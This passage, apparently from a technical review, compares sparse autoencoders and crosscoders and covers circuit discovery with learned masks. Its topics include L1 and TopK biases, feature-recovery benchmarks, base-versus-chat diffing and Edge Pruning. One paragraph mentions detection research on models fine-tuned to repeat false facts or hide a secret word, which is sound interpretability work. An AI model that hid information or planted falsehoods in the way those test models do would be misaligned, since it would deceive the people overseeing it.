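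Moving from TopK to ReLU with L1 changes both the activation function and the loss, so Delisle and Tan separated the two effects by adding an L1 penalty to TopK. On GPT-2, a penalty weight of 0.3 raised agreement across all latents from 46% to 57%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. On Pythia-1.4B, a weight of 1 raised agreement from 62.5% to 79.4%, about four fifths of the way to the ReLU SAE's 83.5%, while the error outside the dominant direction rose by only 3%. So most of the ReLU SAE's higher agreement on this model comes from the penalty rather than the activation function.

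The effect on the 50 most important latents was larger still. With the weight of 0.3 on GPT-2, their agreement rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Delisle and Tan give a geometric explanation. Suppose an activation is a times the dominant direction v. One latent that points along v can reproduce it with a value of a. Two latents tilted by 60° to opposite sides of v can also reproduce it, because their sideways parts cancel, but each needs a value of a, for a total of 2a. TopK with k = 64 allows either solution and does not favour the one with the smaller total. Another run can tilt its two latents along a perpendicular sideways axis, and their cosines with the first pair would be only 0.25. An L1 penalty favours the single aligned latent, which every run can find.

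The trained dictionaries only partly fit this explanation. On GPT-2, the penalty increased the number of partially aligned latents from about 65 to 1,307 per run, rather than replacing the tilted latents with one aligned latent. However, 72% of the partially aligned latents now recurred, compared with 3% before. The solution found with the penalty was repeatable but more complicated than the one in the argument.

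Even so, this is direct evidence of structural bias in a real language model. At nearly the same sparsity and error, training with the smooth penalty produced a different kind of dictionary, one of many that score about equally on the hard objective.

The results for the top 50 also depend on how researchers rank the latents. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, leaving out the first token of each text when measuring importance raised TopK agreement from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. This helps reconcile the results with those of Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that stable features carry most of the useful signal. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility across whole dictionaries. The correlation reversed only at the very top of the ranking, in models with a strongly dominant direction.

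Gated SAEs also test the role of the penalty, because their L1 term gives no gradient to the parameters that set only the size of a latent's value. On GPT-2, only 11% of their top 50 latents recurred. Adding an L1 penalty on the values, with a weight of 0.1, raised this share to 92%. The share still reached 89% when the added penalty updated only the size parameters, but it was 10% when the penalty updated only the shared encoder weights. Including an L1 term in the loss is therefore not enough to make the latents recur, and its effect depends on which parameters it can change.

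### Sparsity level and training data

The number of active latents, k, can affect agreement more than the activation function does. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, after training on 1 billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. At k = 256, stability was near zero for every amount of training data tested. This may be because a larger k allows more combinations of latents that reconstruct an input equally well.

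The table sets these changes side by side. The studies match latents by different rules, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Change | SAEs | Agreement before (%) | Agreement after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK to BatchTopK | GPT-2 | 47 | 43 |
| L1 penalty added to TopK | GPT-2 | 46 | 57 |
| TopK to ReLU with L1 | GPT-2 | 47 | 75 |
| Training data from 5 to 50 million tokens | BatchTopK, Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 29 |
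| k from 64 to 256 | trained on 1 billion tokens | 64 | near 0 |

Sparsity cannot explain the L1 advantage in Delisle and Tan's comparison, because the numbers of active latents were close. Training length might explain some of it, since their SAEs drew about 82 million samples from a store of 5 million activations, and the TopK dictionaries might have agreed more after longer training. But Paulo and Belrose independently found a similar ordering on GPT-2, so the L1 advantage is unlikely to come only from Delisle and Tan's training setup.

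### Agreement without correctness

High agreement does not mean that the features are correct, as the lasso example showed in the constructed regression. In Delisle and Tan's experiments on Pythia-1.4B, 93% of latents recurred across seeds at the strongest penalty, more than at any weaker setting. But only about 8 latents were active per token, and the SAE left 54% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, compared with 23% without the penalty.

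The training procedure can also create agreement between SAEs. Liu found that resetting dead latents during training raised the average best cosine to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level seen without resets. Liu calls the temporary rise phantom consistency because it came from the training procedure and not from learned structure. Shared starting weights are another possible source of agreement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose suspect this accounts for some of the reported similarity between SAEs on neighbouring layers.

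To measure correctness directly, researchers need data whose features they already know.

### Recovering planted features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space. Each feature is a direction, and each sample is the sum of its active features, 34 on average, plus a constant offset. The most common features have a base probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 features belong to trees in which a feature can be active only when its parent is, as a golden retriever is always a dog. Features with the same parent are never active together.

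The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real models also contain more features than any SAE has latents. They trained SAEs with an average of 15 to 45 active latents, using five seeds at each level. An automatic controller adjusted the penalties of the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs to reach the intended sparsity, so that all methods were compared at the same average number of active latents.

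They scored the results in two ways:

- **Mean correlation coefficient (MCC).** The Hungarian algorithm pairs latents with planted directions. The score is the average absolute cosine of the pairs, so it measures whether the directions are right.
- **F1.** Each latent serves as a detector for the planted feature closest to its direction. Precision P is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall R is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), averaged over latents.

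For example, suppose a feature is present in 100 samples and its latent is active in 120, of which 88 contain the feature. Precision is 0.73, recall is 0.88 and F1 is 0.80. A latent can point in exactly the right direction and still have a low F1 if its threshold is so low that other features activate it.

JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs had nearly identical F1 scores with 20 or 25 active latents, and their MCC and reconstruction were also close. On these data, their different ways of selecting latents had little effect on how well they recovered the planted features.

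Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, although they reconstructed the input poorly. In this benchmark, they use the BatchTopK activation function but sum the reconstruction losses from the first 128, 512, 2,048 and all 4,096 latents. Each group has to reconstruct the input on its own, which encourages the early latents to represent common, general features. The improvement over BatchTopK SAEs therefore comes from the loss, not the activation function.

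The best F1 for a Matryoshka SAE was about 0.88, while supervised probes, which are linear classifiers trained with the correct labels, averaged 0.974. The comparison is somewhat uneven because each probe had its own tuned threshold, and the probes covered the 4,096 most common features, while the SAE score covers whichever features the latents came closest to. It still shows that a linear rule can detect the common features almost perfectly from the activations, and that the SAEs do not use all of the available information.

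Reconstruction is a poor substitute for these scores. Another method, matching pursuit, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. It selects latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by packing them into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit's reconstruction improved, but it recovered the features less well.

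L1-trained SAEs had the best MCC of all the methods when the strength of a feature varied widely from one appearance to the next. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation of this strength from 0.5 to 10, while the average stayed at the benchmark's default of around 4 to 5. MCC rose for every method because strong appearances make a feature's direction stand out, but F1 fell because weak appearances are hard to tell apart from overlap with other features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why L1 recovered the directions best.

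The advantage did not extend to other kinds of data. On data with deeper trees of features, L1-trained SAEs did poorly on every measure. Their high agreement between seeds on language models therefore does not guarantee that they find the right features. These results also do not prove that they find the wrong features in language models, where the strengths and relationships of the true features are unknown.

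### Too few or too many active latents

The number of active latents affects correctness as well as agreement. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied this number using synthetic data with perpendicular features. Their smallest test had five features, with two active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five correctly. With an average of 1.8, the SAE moved away from the correct features even though training started from them.

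For example, suppose that features A and B are perpendicular and have a strength of 1, that half of the inputs containing B also contain A, and that the SAE can use only one latent per input. A latent that points exactly along B reconstructs B perfectly when it appears alone, but leaves out A when both are present. Its average squared error over the inputs that contain B is 0.5. Tilting the latent by 32° towards A lowers this error to 0.19, so training favours a latent that mixes the two features.

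The tilted latent still has a cosine of 0.85 with B. If training produces the same tilt with every seed, the latents match perfectly across runs even though all of them are wrong. When two features rarely occur together, the latent for one instead acquires a negative component of the other.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then used 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an average of 5 active latents had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE that contained the true features had 4.88 at the same sparsity. They prove that when the SAE has too few active latents, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. A plot of error against sparsity would lead a researcher to reject the correct SAE. Feature mixing affected every latent in the SAE with an average of 5 active latents. An SAE with an average of 18 also mixed features, but many of its latents were still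 correct.

In this test, the SAE learned the correct features when the number of active latents fell gradually from 20 to 11, but kept many incorrect ones when it rose from 2 to 11. Features learned under too tight a limit form a local minimum that later training does not fully escape. This supports schedules that move from dense to sparse, such as gradually increasing the sparsity penalty in JumpReLU training.

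JumpReLU was less sensitive to an excess of active latents than BatchTopK. In the synthetic tests, the JumpReLU SAE stayed close to the correct average of 11 active latents across a wide range of penalty weights. With BatchTopK, the user fixes the average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained both types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 1 billion tokens and tested how well up to 16 latents could identify known concepts. The two types performed similarly when few latents were active, but JumpReLU did much better when many were. The researchers suspect this is because JumpReLU can adjust each latent's threshold separately, whereas BatchTopK uses one threshold for all latents after training.

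The correct number of active latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B is unknown, but concept detection peaked at around 200 on the layers tested. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100. If the *Neighbor Crowding* results hold for these models, setting k near 200 would improve concept detection but reduce agreement between seeds. A researcher who chose the sparsity level by agreement alone could end up with latents that are stable across seeds but mix several features.

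### Comparisons that hold the recipe fixed

Published SAEs usually differ in more than their activation function. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of these differences using latents that respond to a single word and its variants. Such latents are easy to match between SAEs by word. They removed each latent's contribution from the language model's activations and measured how many places the word dropped in the model's ranking of possible outputs. This tests how much the model's prediction depends on the latent, not whether two SAEs found the same features.

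Across 627 matched pairs on two Gemma models, removing a latent from a BatchTopK SAE lowered the word's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope. But the BatchTopK SAEs had twice as many latents and were trained differently. When Cho and colleagues compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with the same number of latents and similar training, on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the JumpReLU latents had the larger effect. For 142 matched words, the drop was 311 places for JumpReLU and 200 for TopK.

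The reversal is weak evidence about the activation functions themselves. The two comparisons used different hard variants, BatchTopK and TopK, and the controlled one covered a single layer with a modest statistical result (p = 0.036). The reversal also depends on the measure used. In a related test that was not limited to matched words, Cho and colleagues measured the change in the word's logit, the score from which the model computes the word's probability. TopK latents again had the larger effect at k = 25, where removing one lowered the logit by 0.152, about four times as much as for a JumpReLU SAE with 26 active latents. At k = 100 the TopK figure was only 0.036, close to that of the JumpReLU SAEs, whose effect hardly changed with sparsity.

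Differences in training recipe had a clearer effect than differences in activation function. Cho and colleagues compared the JumpReLU SAE from the controlled test with a Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE trained on the same layer. Removing a latent did about three times as much damage in the first SAE as in the second (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁵). They suggest this is partly because Gemma Scope fixes the length of each decoder direction at 1, which limits how much a single latent can change the activations.

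Cho and colleagues also counted single-word latents in SAEs of seven types, each with about 16,000 latents, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The count was 150 for TopK, 156 for BatchTopK, 157 for JumpReLU, and 162 for both ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. These counts give no sign that hard selection favours or suppresses this kind of feature, though the SAEs may have found different words.

Gated SAEs had 63 single-word latents and SAEs trained with p-annealing had 68, both fewer than half as many as the ordinary ReLU SAE. Since p-annealing keeps the ReLU, the activation function cannot explain its lower count. The difference must come from the penalty, the sparsity level or another part of the training setup.

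## Comparing two models: features produced by the L1 penalty

The true features of a language model are unknown, but comparing two related models makes one kind of error easier to detect. If a method reports that a feature exists in only one of the models, researchers can look for it in the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* for a method that uses an L1 penalty. About two thirds of the features it assigned to one model were present in both. When they replaced the penalty with a hard limit on the number of active latents, almost none of the features assigned to one model were present in both.

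### How a crosscoder labels a feature

Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model to predict text and then fine-tuning it on conversations. To find out what fine-tuning changes, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a kind of SAE that reads the activations of both models on the same text. Each latent has a single value fⱼ but two dictionary directions, bⱼ for the base model and cⱼ for the chat model. Leaving out constant offsets, the reconstructions are

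x̂_base = Σⱼ fⱼbⱼ and x̂_chat = Σⱼ fⱼcⱼ

and the training loss is

‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

If a concept exists only in the chat model, its latent has no use for a base direction, and the penalty should shrink that direction to zero. Researchers therefore label latents by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

Δⱼ = ½(1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖bⱼ‖, ‖cⱼ‖))

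Δ is 1 when the base direction has zero length, 0.5 when the two directions are equally long, and 0 when the chat direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, so its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Latents with Δ between 0.4 and 0.6 count as shared, and those with Δ up to 0.1 as base-only.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, points out that the penalty encourages latents to belong to one model because it adds the two lengths separately. The slope of the sum with respect to ‖b‖ stays at 1 as b shrinks, so the penalty can push b all the way to zero. A penalty on the combined length √(‖b‖² + ‖c‖²) does not have this effect, because its slope falls to zero as b shrinks. Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which the L1 penalty produces false chat-only labels.

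### Complete shrinkage

The penalty can remove a base direction that would improve the reconstruction. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model whenever it appears. If the latent contributes an amount r to the base reconstruction, the squared error is (0.4 − r)² and the penalty is λr, so the best r is max(0.4 − λ/2, 0). At λ = 0.8, the base contribution is 0, and the same calculation for the chat model gives 0.6. Δ is then 1, and the latent looks chat-only. Without the penalty, Δ would be 0.8, which is too low for that label.

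The L1 penalty shrinks features here as it does in an ordinary SAE, but here the shrinkage also changes a feature's label. The concept is still in the base model's activations, so it becomes part of the reconstruction error.

### Latent decoupling

The penalty also does not discourage splitting one shared concept into two latents. Suppose a concept appears in both models with activation 1, and its direction in each model has length 1. The penalty for a single shared latent is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The penalty for a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are always active together is also 2, since 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2. Both solutions give the same reconstructions, so they have the same L1 loss. An L0 penalty would favor the shared latent because it counts one active latent instead of two.

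A small difference between the models can explain why training would choose the split, which a tie alone cannot. Suppose the concept appears in both models on 60 inputs, in the chat model alone on 20, and in the base model alone on 20. An accurate description needs three latents, one for each case. But two latents can give the same reconstructions if one is active whenever the concept appears in the chat model and the other whenever it appears in the base model.

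| Dictionary | Latents used | Total L1 cost | Total active count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only | 3 | 160 | 100 |
| Chat-only and base-only | 2 | 160 | 160 |

The L1 penalty is again the same for both dictionaries, but the second frees a latent for another concept. A crosscoder with too few latents for all the concepts would therefore tend to learn the second dictionary. A limit on the number of active latents favours the first, as long as the crosscoder has room for the third latent.

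In a trained L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Not all of these pairs are errors. In about 60% of them, the two latents were mostly active on different inputs, so the models may represent the same concept but use it in different contexts.

Decoupling may also help explain a puzzle reported by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, whose L1 crosscoders had nearly the same number of exclusive features for each model. Each split adds one exclusive latent for each model. When they generated synthetic features that often appeared in one model without the other, the crosscoder also produced matching sets of exclusive features.

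### Searching for the feature in the base model

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time, and were trained on the same mixture of web and chat text.

To check the labels, they developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a latent's chat direction and finds the multiple β that best fits some target y in the base model:

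β_base = the β that minimises Σₓ ‖β·fⱼ(x)·cⱼ − y(x)‖²

They compute β_chat in the same way from the chat model and take the ratio β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Two choices of target separate the two errors:

- For the **error ratio**, y is what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. Complete shrinkage raises this ratio, because the missing feature is in the base model's remainder.
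- For the **reconstruction ratio**, y is the crosscoder's own reconstruction. Latent decoupling raises this ratio, because other latents have rebuilt the feature in the base model.

A chat-only latent passes if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The cut-offs are above zero because even a genuine chat feature can overlap with other features in the base model.

The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents labelled chat-only, and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. The published counts and rankings imply that at most 982 of the 3,176 L1 latents (31%) pass both cut-offs, compared with at least 125 of the 134 BatchTopK latents.

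The same contrast appeared in other pairs of models. In the table, a label counts as false if the latent's ratio is above 0.6, which is a more lenient standard.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: latents labelled exclusive | L1: false (%) | BatchTopK: latents labelled exclusive | BatchTopK: false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1 | 134 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5 | 97 | 13.4 |
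| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1 | 17 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3 | 0 | – |

An L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the two Gemma models also showed both errors, with even higher error ratios.

The longer L1 lists did not contain more genuine features. On Gemma chat, 201 of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents had both ratios below 0.4. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 979 such latents when those with Δ below 0.9 were also counted. The fixed cut-off on Δ therefore excludes many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-specific latents. In the last two rows of the table it excludes all of them, so the lack of false labels there is not evidence of accuracy.

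### Whether the latents affect chat behaviour

Latent scaling measures only how well a latent fits the activations, so Minder and colleagues also tested the effect on the model's output. They took the base model's activations, added the chat contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predicted probabilities and those of the real chat model. If the selected latents capture what chat training changed, adding them should reduce this divergence.

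They took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each crosscoder and tested the upper and lower halves separately. Near the start of a response, where the two models differ most, the upper half of the BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap and the lower half only 6%. The upper half of the L1 latents did no better than the lower half, and sometimes did worse. When they ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the upper half nearly matched BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful chat latents, but ranking by Δ did not separate them from the false ones.

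Adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap for both crosscoders. The two dictionaries captured the change in early behaviour equally well, but through different latents. A researcher who checked only the total effect would have seen no problem with the L1 version.

### How strong the evidence is

This comparison comes closer to isolating structural bias than most other comparisons of relaxations on real language models. The models, layer, text and dictionary size were the same, and the sparsity was similar. The form of the L1 loss predicts both errors. The test on the chat model's output uses neither the penalty nor the lengths of the directions. The contrast also recurred in several pairs of models, so it is unlikely to come from chance differences between training runs.

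However, the comparison changed more than the penalty. BatchTopK has a different activation function and an extra loss that revives dead latents. The directions also started with length 0.05 in the L1 crosscoder and 1.0 in the BatchTopK one, because each needed a different value to train well. Adding an L1 penalty to a BatchTopK crosscoder, as Delisle and Tan did with a TopK SAE, would show how many of the false labels come from the penalty alone.

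Latent scaling also cannot show whether a genuine chat-only latent represents a concept learned during chat training or an existing concept that the chat model uses in new situations, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge.

### BatchTopK's preference for shared features

BatchTopK crosscoders have a different bias, toward shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, and a chat-only latent that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. If only one latent can be active, the crosscoder keeps the shared one. The shared latent is better under the hard objective, so this is not a structural bias of a relaxation. It arises because the objective rewards reconstructing both models, whereas the researcher wants to find the differences between them. Selecting latents separately for each model produced more chat-only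 latents but no more genuine ones, and it increased decoupling.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a related effect with an L1 penalty. Features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. In synthetic data, this happened only when latents were scarce, which suggests that an exclusive latent is then learned only if it covers several concepts. They reduced the problem by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and penalizing those latents much less.

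Another option is to avoid reconstructing the shared features. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained a BatchTopK SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in output, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A version with 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the advantage did not depend on a large dictionary.

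Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) confirm in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that hard selection can miss real differences. They planted 2,048 concepts in synthetic data, about 50 of them exclusive to each model, and found that BatchTopK crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. They then reserved some latents for each model by fixing those latents' directions in the other model at zero. This recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false ones too. When they compared Llama and Qwen models this way, one broad political feature appeared with all three seeds, but several others appeared with only two.

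Small changes are even easier to miss. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models fine-tuned for narrow behaviours, such as repeating a false fact or hiding a secret word. A standard BatchTopK crosscoder found a latent that controlled the behaviour in only four or five of them (the paper gives both figures). Their version found one in all ten. It reserves most of its latents for differences between the two models and adds a loss for reconstructing the difference in their activations.

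A label based on length can also miss a difference in direction. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two models with different designs and found latents with similar lengths in both models but opposite directions. Minder and colleagues' results suggest that this is a bigger problem for BatchTopK. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of the shared latents had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Some of the remaining shared latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder may combine two different features that tend to occur together, since a combined latent counts only once toward the L0 limit.

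Kassem and colleagues checked for false differences by comparing a model with an exact copy of itself. Their crosscoder found none, and its length measure stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. The same test could measure decoupling in an L1 crosscoder, because any latent exclusive to one model would be false. The two sets of directions would need different starting weights, though, because otherwise identical activations would give them identical updates and no latent could become exclusive.

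## Finding circuits in trained models with learned masks

To find the circuit behind a behaviour, researchers freeze a trained model and learn only a mask over its parts. Unlike in ordinary pruning, the weights do not change while the mask is learned, but this also means they cannot adapt when soft masks become hard ones. Researchers must also choose what replaces a removed part, and this choice can change which circuit they find.

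### Subnetwork probing

Researchers often test what a language model has learned by training a small classifier, or probe, on its activations. A high score can be misleading, because the probe itself may have learned the task. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, instead searched the language model BERT for a subnetwork that performs the task.

They gave each weight, or each neuron, a hard concrete gate. A closed gate sets the weights behind it to zero. Gradient descent trained the gates together with a simple output layer, while BERT's weights stayed fixed. The penalty on the expected number of open gates was zero for the first quarter of training, rose steadily over the next half and then stayed constant. Finally, a threshold turns each gate into 0 or 1, as *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes.

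On parsing, the task of finding grammatical links between words, the subnetworks scored 86.9 and a probe with one hidden layer scored 76.7. When Cao and colleagues reset all of BERT's weights to random values, the subnetworks scored 39.8 and the probe 42.8. The masks were therefore better at finding what BERT had learned and slightly worse at learning the task from random weights.

### Edge Pruning

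A gate on a neuron removes it from every computation that uses it. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) puts gates on individual connections instead. In a transformer, every attention head and every MLP (a block that processes each position separately) adds its output to a running sum, which later components take as input. Each component's contribution to each later one counts as an edge, so the language model GPT-2 Small has about 32,500 edges.

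Replacing a contribution with zero can give later components inputs that they never receive in normal use. Edge Pruning replaces it with the activation from a corrupted prompt. For example, GPT-2 should complete "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a drink to" with "Anna". A corrupted version keeps the sentence and changes the names, so a removed edge carries a realistic activation with the wrong information. With a mask zⱼᵢ on the edge from component j to component i, the input to i is

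Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ·yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ)·ỹⱼ]

where yⱼ is the real output of j and ỹⱼ its output on the corrupted prompt.

The masks are hard concrete gates. Training minimises the KL divergence between the outputs of the masked model and the full model, plus a term that controls the sparsity s:

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

The target t rises from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps, so the circuit moves from dense to sparse. Gradient ascent on λ₁ and λ₂ strengthens the term while the masks miss the target. Some runs end with t = 1.1, which no mask can reach, so that the term keeps pushing the masks towards sparsity. Each component also has its own mask, which multiplies the masks of all its outgoing edges. Without these extra masks, high sparsity was hard to reach.

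To round the masks while preserving their total, the method averages their values, then searches for a threshold that keeps that fraction of the edges. If 10 of 1,000 masks are at 1, 40 are near 0.5 and the rest are at 0, the total is about 30, so the method keeps the 10 edges at 1 and the highest 20 of the 40 near 0.5. The thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Comparison with greedy search and gradient scores

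Two older methods work on the same graph without learning a mask. ACDC, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), works backwards from the output and tests one edge at a time. It permanently removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once and keeps the k edges with the highest scores.

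Redundant edges cause trouble for both ACDC and gradient scores. Suppose a component outputs min(1, a + b), where edges A and B carry the inputs a and b. Each input is 1 on the real prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so either edge alone gives the correct output of 1. ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first and must then keep the other. With both edges open, the slope with respect to each input is 0, so both edges get a gradient score of 0, and pruning by that score may remove both.

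Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on completing a sentence with the right name, using 30 sentence templates. All the circuits in the table leave out about 96.6% of the edges. Lower divergence means a closer match to the full model.

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time (s) | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 | 3.78 | 12,260 |
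| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 | 0.20 | 3,042 |

An Edge Pruning circuit with 1.2% of the edges matched the full model as closely as an ACDC circuit with 3.2% did. The advantage was small on simpler tasks, such as choosing between "he" and "she".

Edge Pruning also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges. It found a circuit of 1,041 edges that evaluated logical expressions with 79.3% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for the full model.

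Bhaskar and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a transformer, to test whether Edge Pruning recovers a known circuit. Edge Pruning found the exact circuit for both programs they tried. ACDC also fully recovers circuits in toy models when zeros replace the removed activations, so this test does not show which method is better. Edge Pruning also needed tuning, because on the program that reverses a list, the sparsity pressure was easily too weak or too strong until they lengthened training from 720 steps to 6,000. Researchers have no exact circuit to tune against in GPT-2, where Edge Pruning and ACDC matched circuits worked out by hand about equally well.

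### Why half-open gates mislead

Learned masks have a different problem with the two redundant edges. If both masks are at ½, the component still outputs min(1, ½ + ½) = 1. The masks sum to 1, just as they do when one edge is open and the other is closed, so a penalty on the sum is the same for both solutions. Rounding with a threshold above ½ then removes both edges, and the output falls to 0. A threshold below ½ keeps both edges, although one is enough.

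The noise in a hard concrete gate makes such a balance less reliable but does not rule out fractional masks. A half-open gate feeds later components a mixture of activations from two prompts, which neither prompt would produce alone. Later components may respond well to the mixture but badly to either pure activation, and because the weights are frozen, they cannot adapt after the mask is rounded. A fractional mask also leaves unclear whether the edge belongs to the circuit.

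*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) identifies this as a likely local minimum, in which an edge settles at its best strength instead of becoming fully open or closed. The remedy there, uniform gradient sampling, learns a probability of keeping each edge. It draws the other edges as fully on or off, gives the edge in question a random strength α between 0 and 1, and takes the slope of the loss L with respect to α. The average of that slope is

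∫₀¹ L′(α) dα = L(1) − L(0)

which is the exact effect of switching the edge on. A straight-through estimator uses the slope at only one setting.

Other methods use binary masks in the forward pass during training, which removes the discretization gap. *SafeSeek* (2026), which looks for circuits behind safety behaviour, trains its masks with a straight-through gradient and describes rounding after training as an inconsistency between training and testing. The pruning method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also applies a step function at every training step.

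Bhaskar and colleagues scored their circuits after rounding the masks, so soft masks did not inflate their results in the comparison with ACDC. Measuring how much rounding hurts performance requires scoring the same masks before and after rounding. The clearest such scores come from a method that deliberately trains on partial masks.

### Training on random partial masks

Edge Pruning takes the model's components as given and learns one mask for a whole task. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, learn the components too, and a separate mask for every input. Their method, SPD, has four steps:

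1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ. Each one responds to a single direction in its input and writes to a single direction in its output.
2. For each input, a small network predicts an importance g_c between 0 and 1 for every component c.
3. It draws a uniform random number r_c and multiplies the component by the mask m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)·r_c, which lies between g_c and 1.
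4. It trains the masked model to reproduce the original output, while a penalty lowers the importances. Another term keeps the sum of the components close to W.

The sparsity penalty is

Σ |g_c|ᵖ, with p > 0

A component with g_c = 0 must be harmless at every strength from 0 to 1, and one with g_c = 1 always stays fully on. The model therefore cannot rely on one carefully tuned combination of component strengths.

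The exponent p still affects how SPD treats redundancy. For the two edges, any pair of importances that sums to at least 1 preserves the output. At p = 2, the penalty is 0.5 for importances of (½, ½) and 1 for (1, 0), so it favours sharing importance between the edges. At p = 1, both penalties are 1. At p = 0.4, the penalty is 1.52 for (½, ½) and 1 for (1, 0), so it favours a single edge.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that p > 1 can nevertheless work. If SPD splits a necessary component into two halves, both halves must be fully on, so the penalty doubles. In a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, splitting an activation of 1 into two of ½ would halve a squared penalty. Their argument does not apply to components that can replace each other.

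In toy networks that squeeze 5 inputs into 2 dimensions, or 40 into 10, SPD recovered the known components with an average cosine similarity of 1.000. Their lengths were 0.993 and 1.010 times the correct ones, respectively. An earlier method, APD, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), selects a fixed number of components by gradient scores. It had shrunk the components to about 0.9 times their correct length.

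The strength of the penalty changed the structure SPD found. In a network with 50 neurons and 100 input features, SPD with a well-chosen penalty treated the output weights as one block whose parts were active together. With a stronger penalty, it split them into roughly one part per feature and reproduced the network less accurately. APD had also split these weights by feature, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a badly chosen number of active components.

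### Masks chosen to do the most damage

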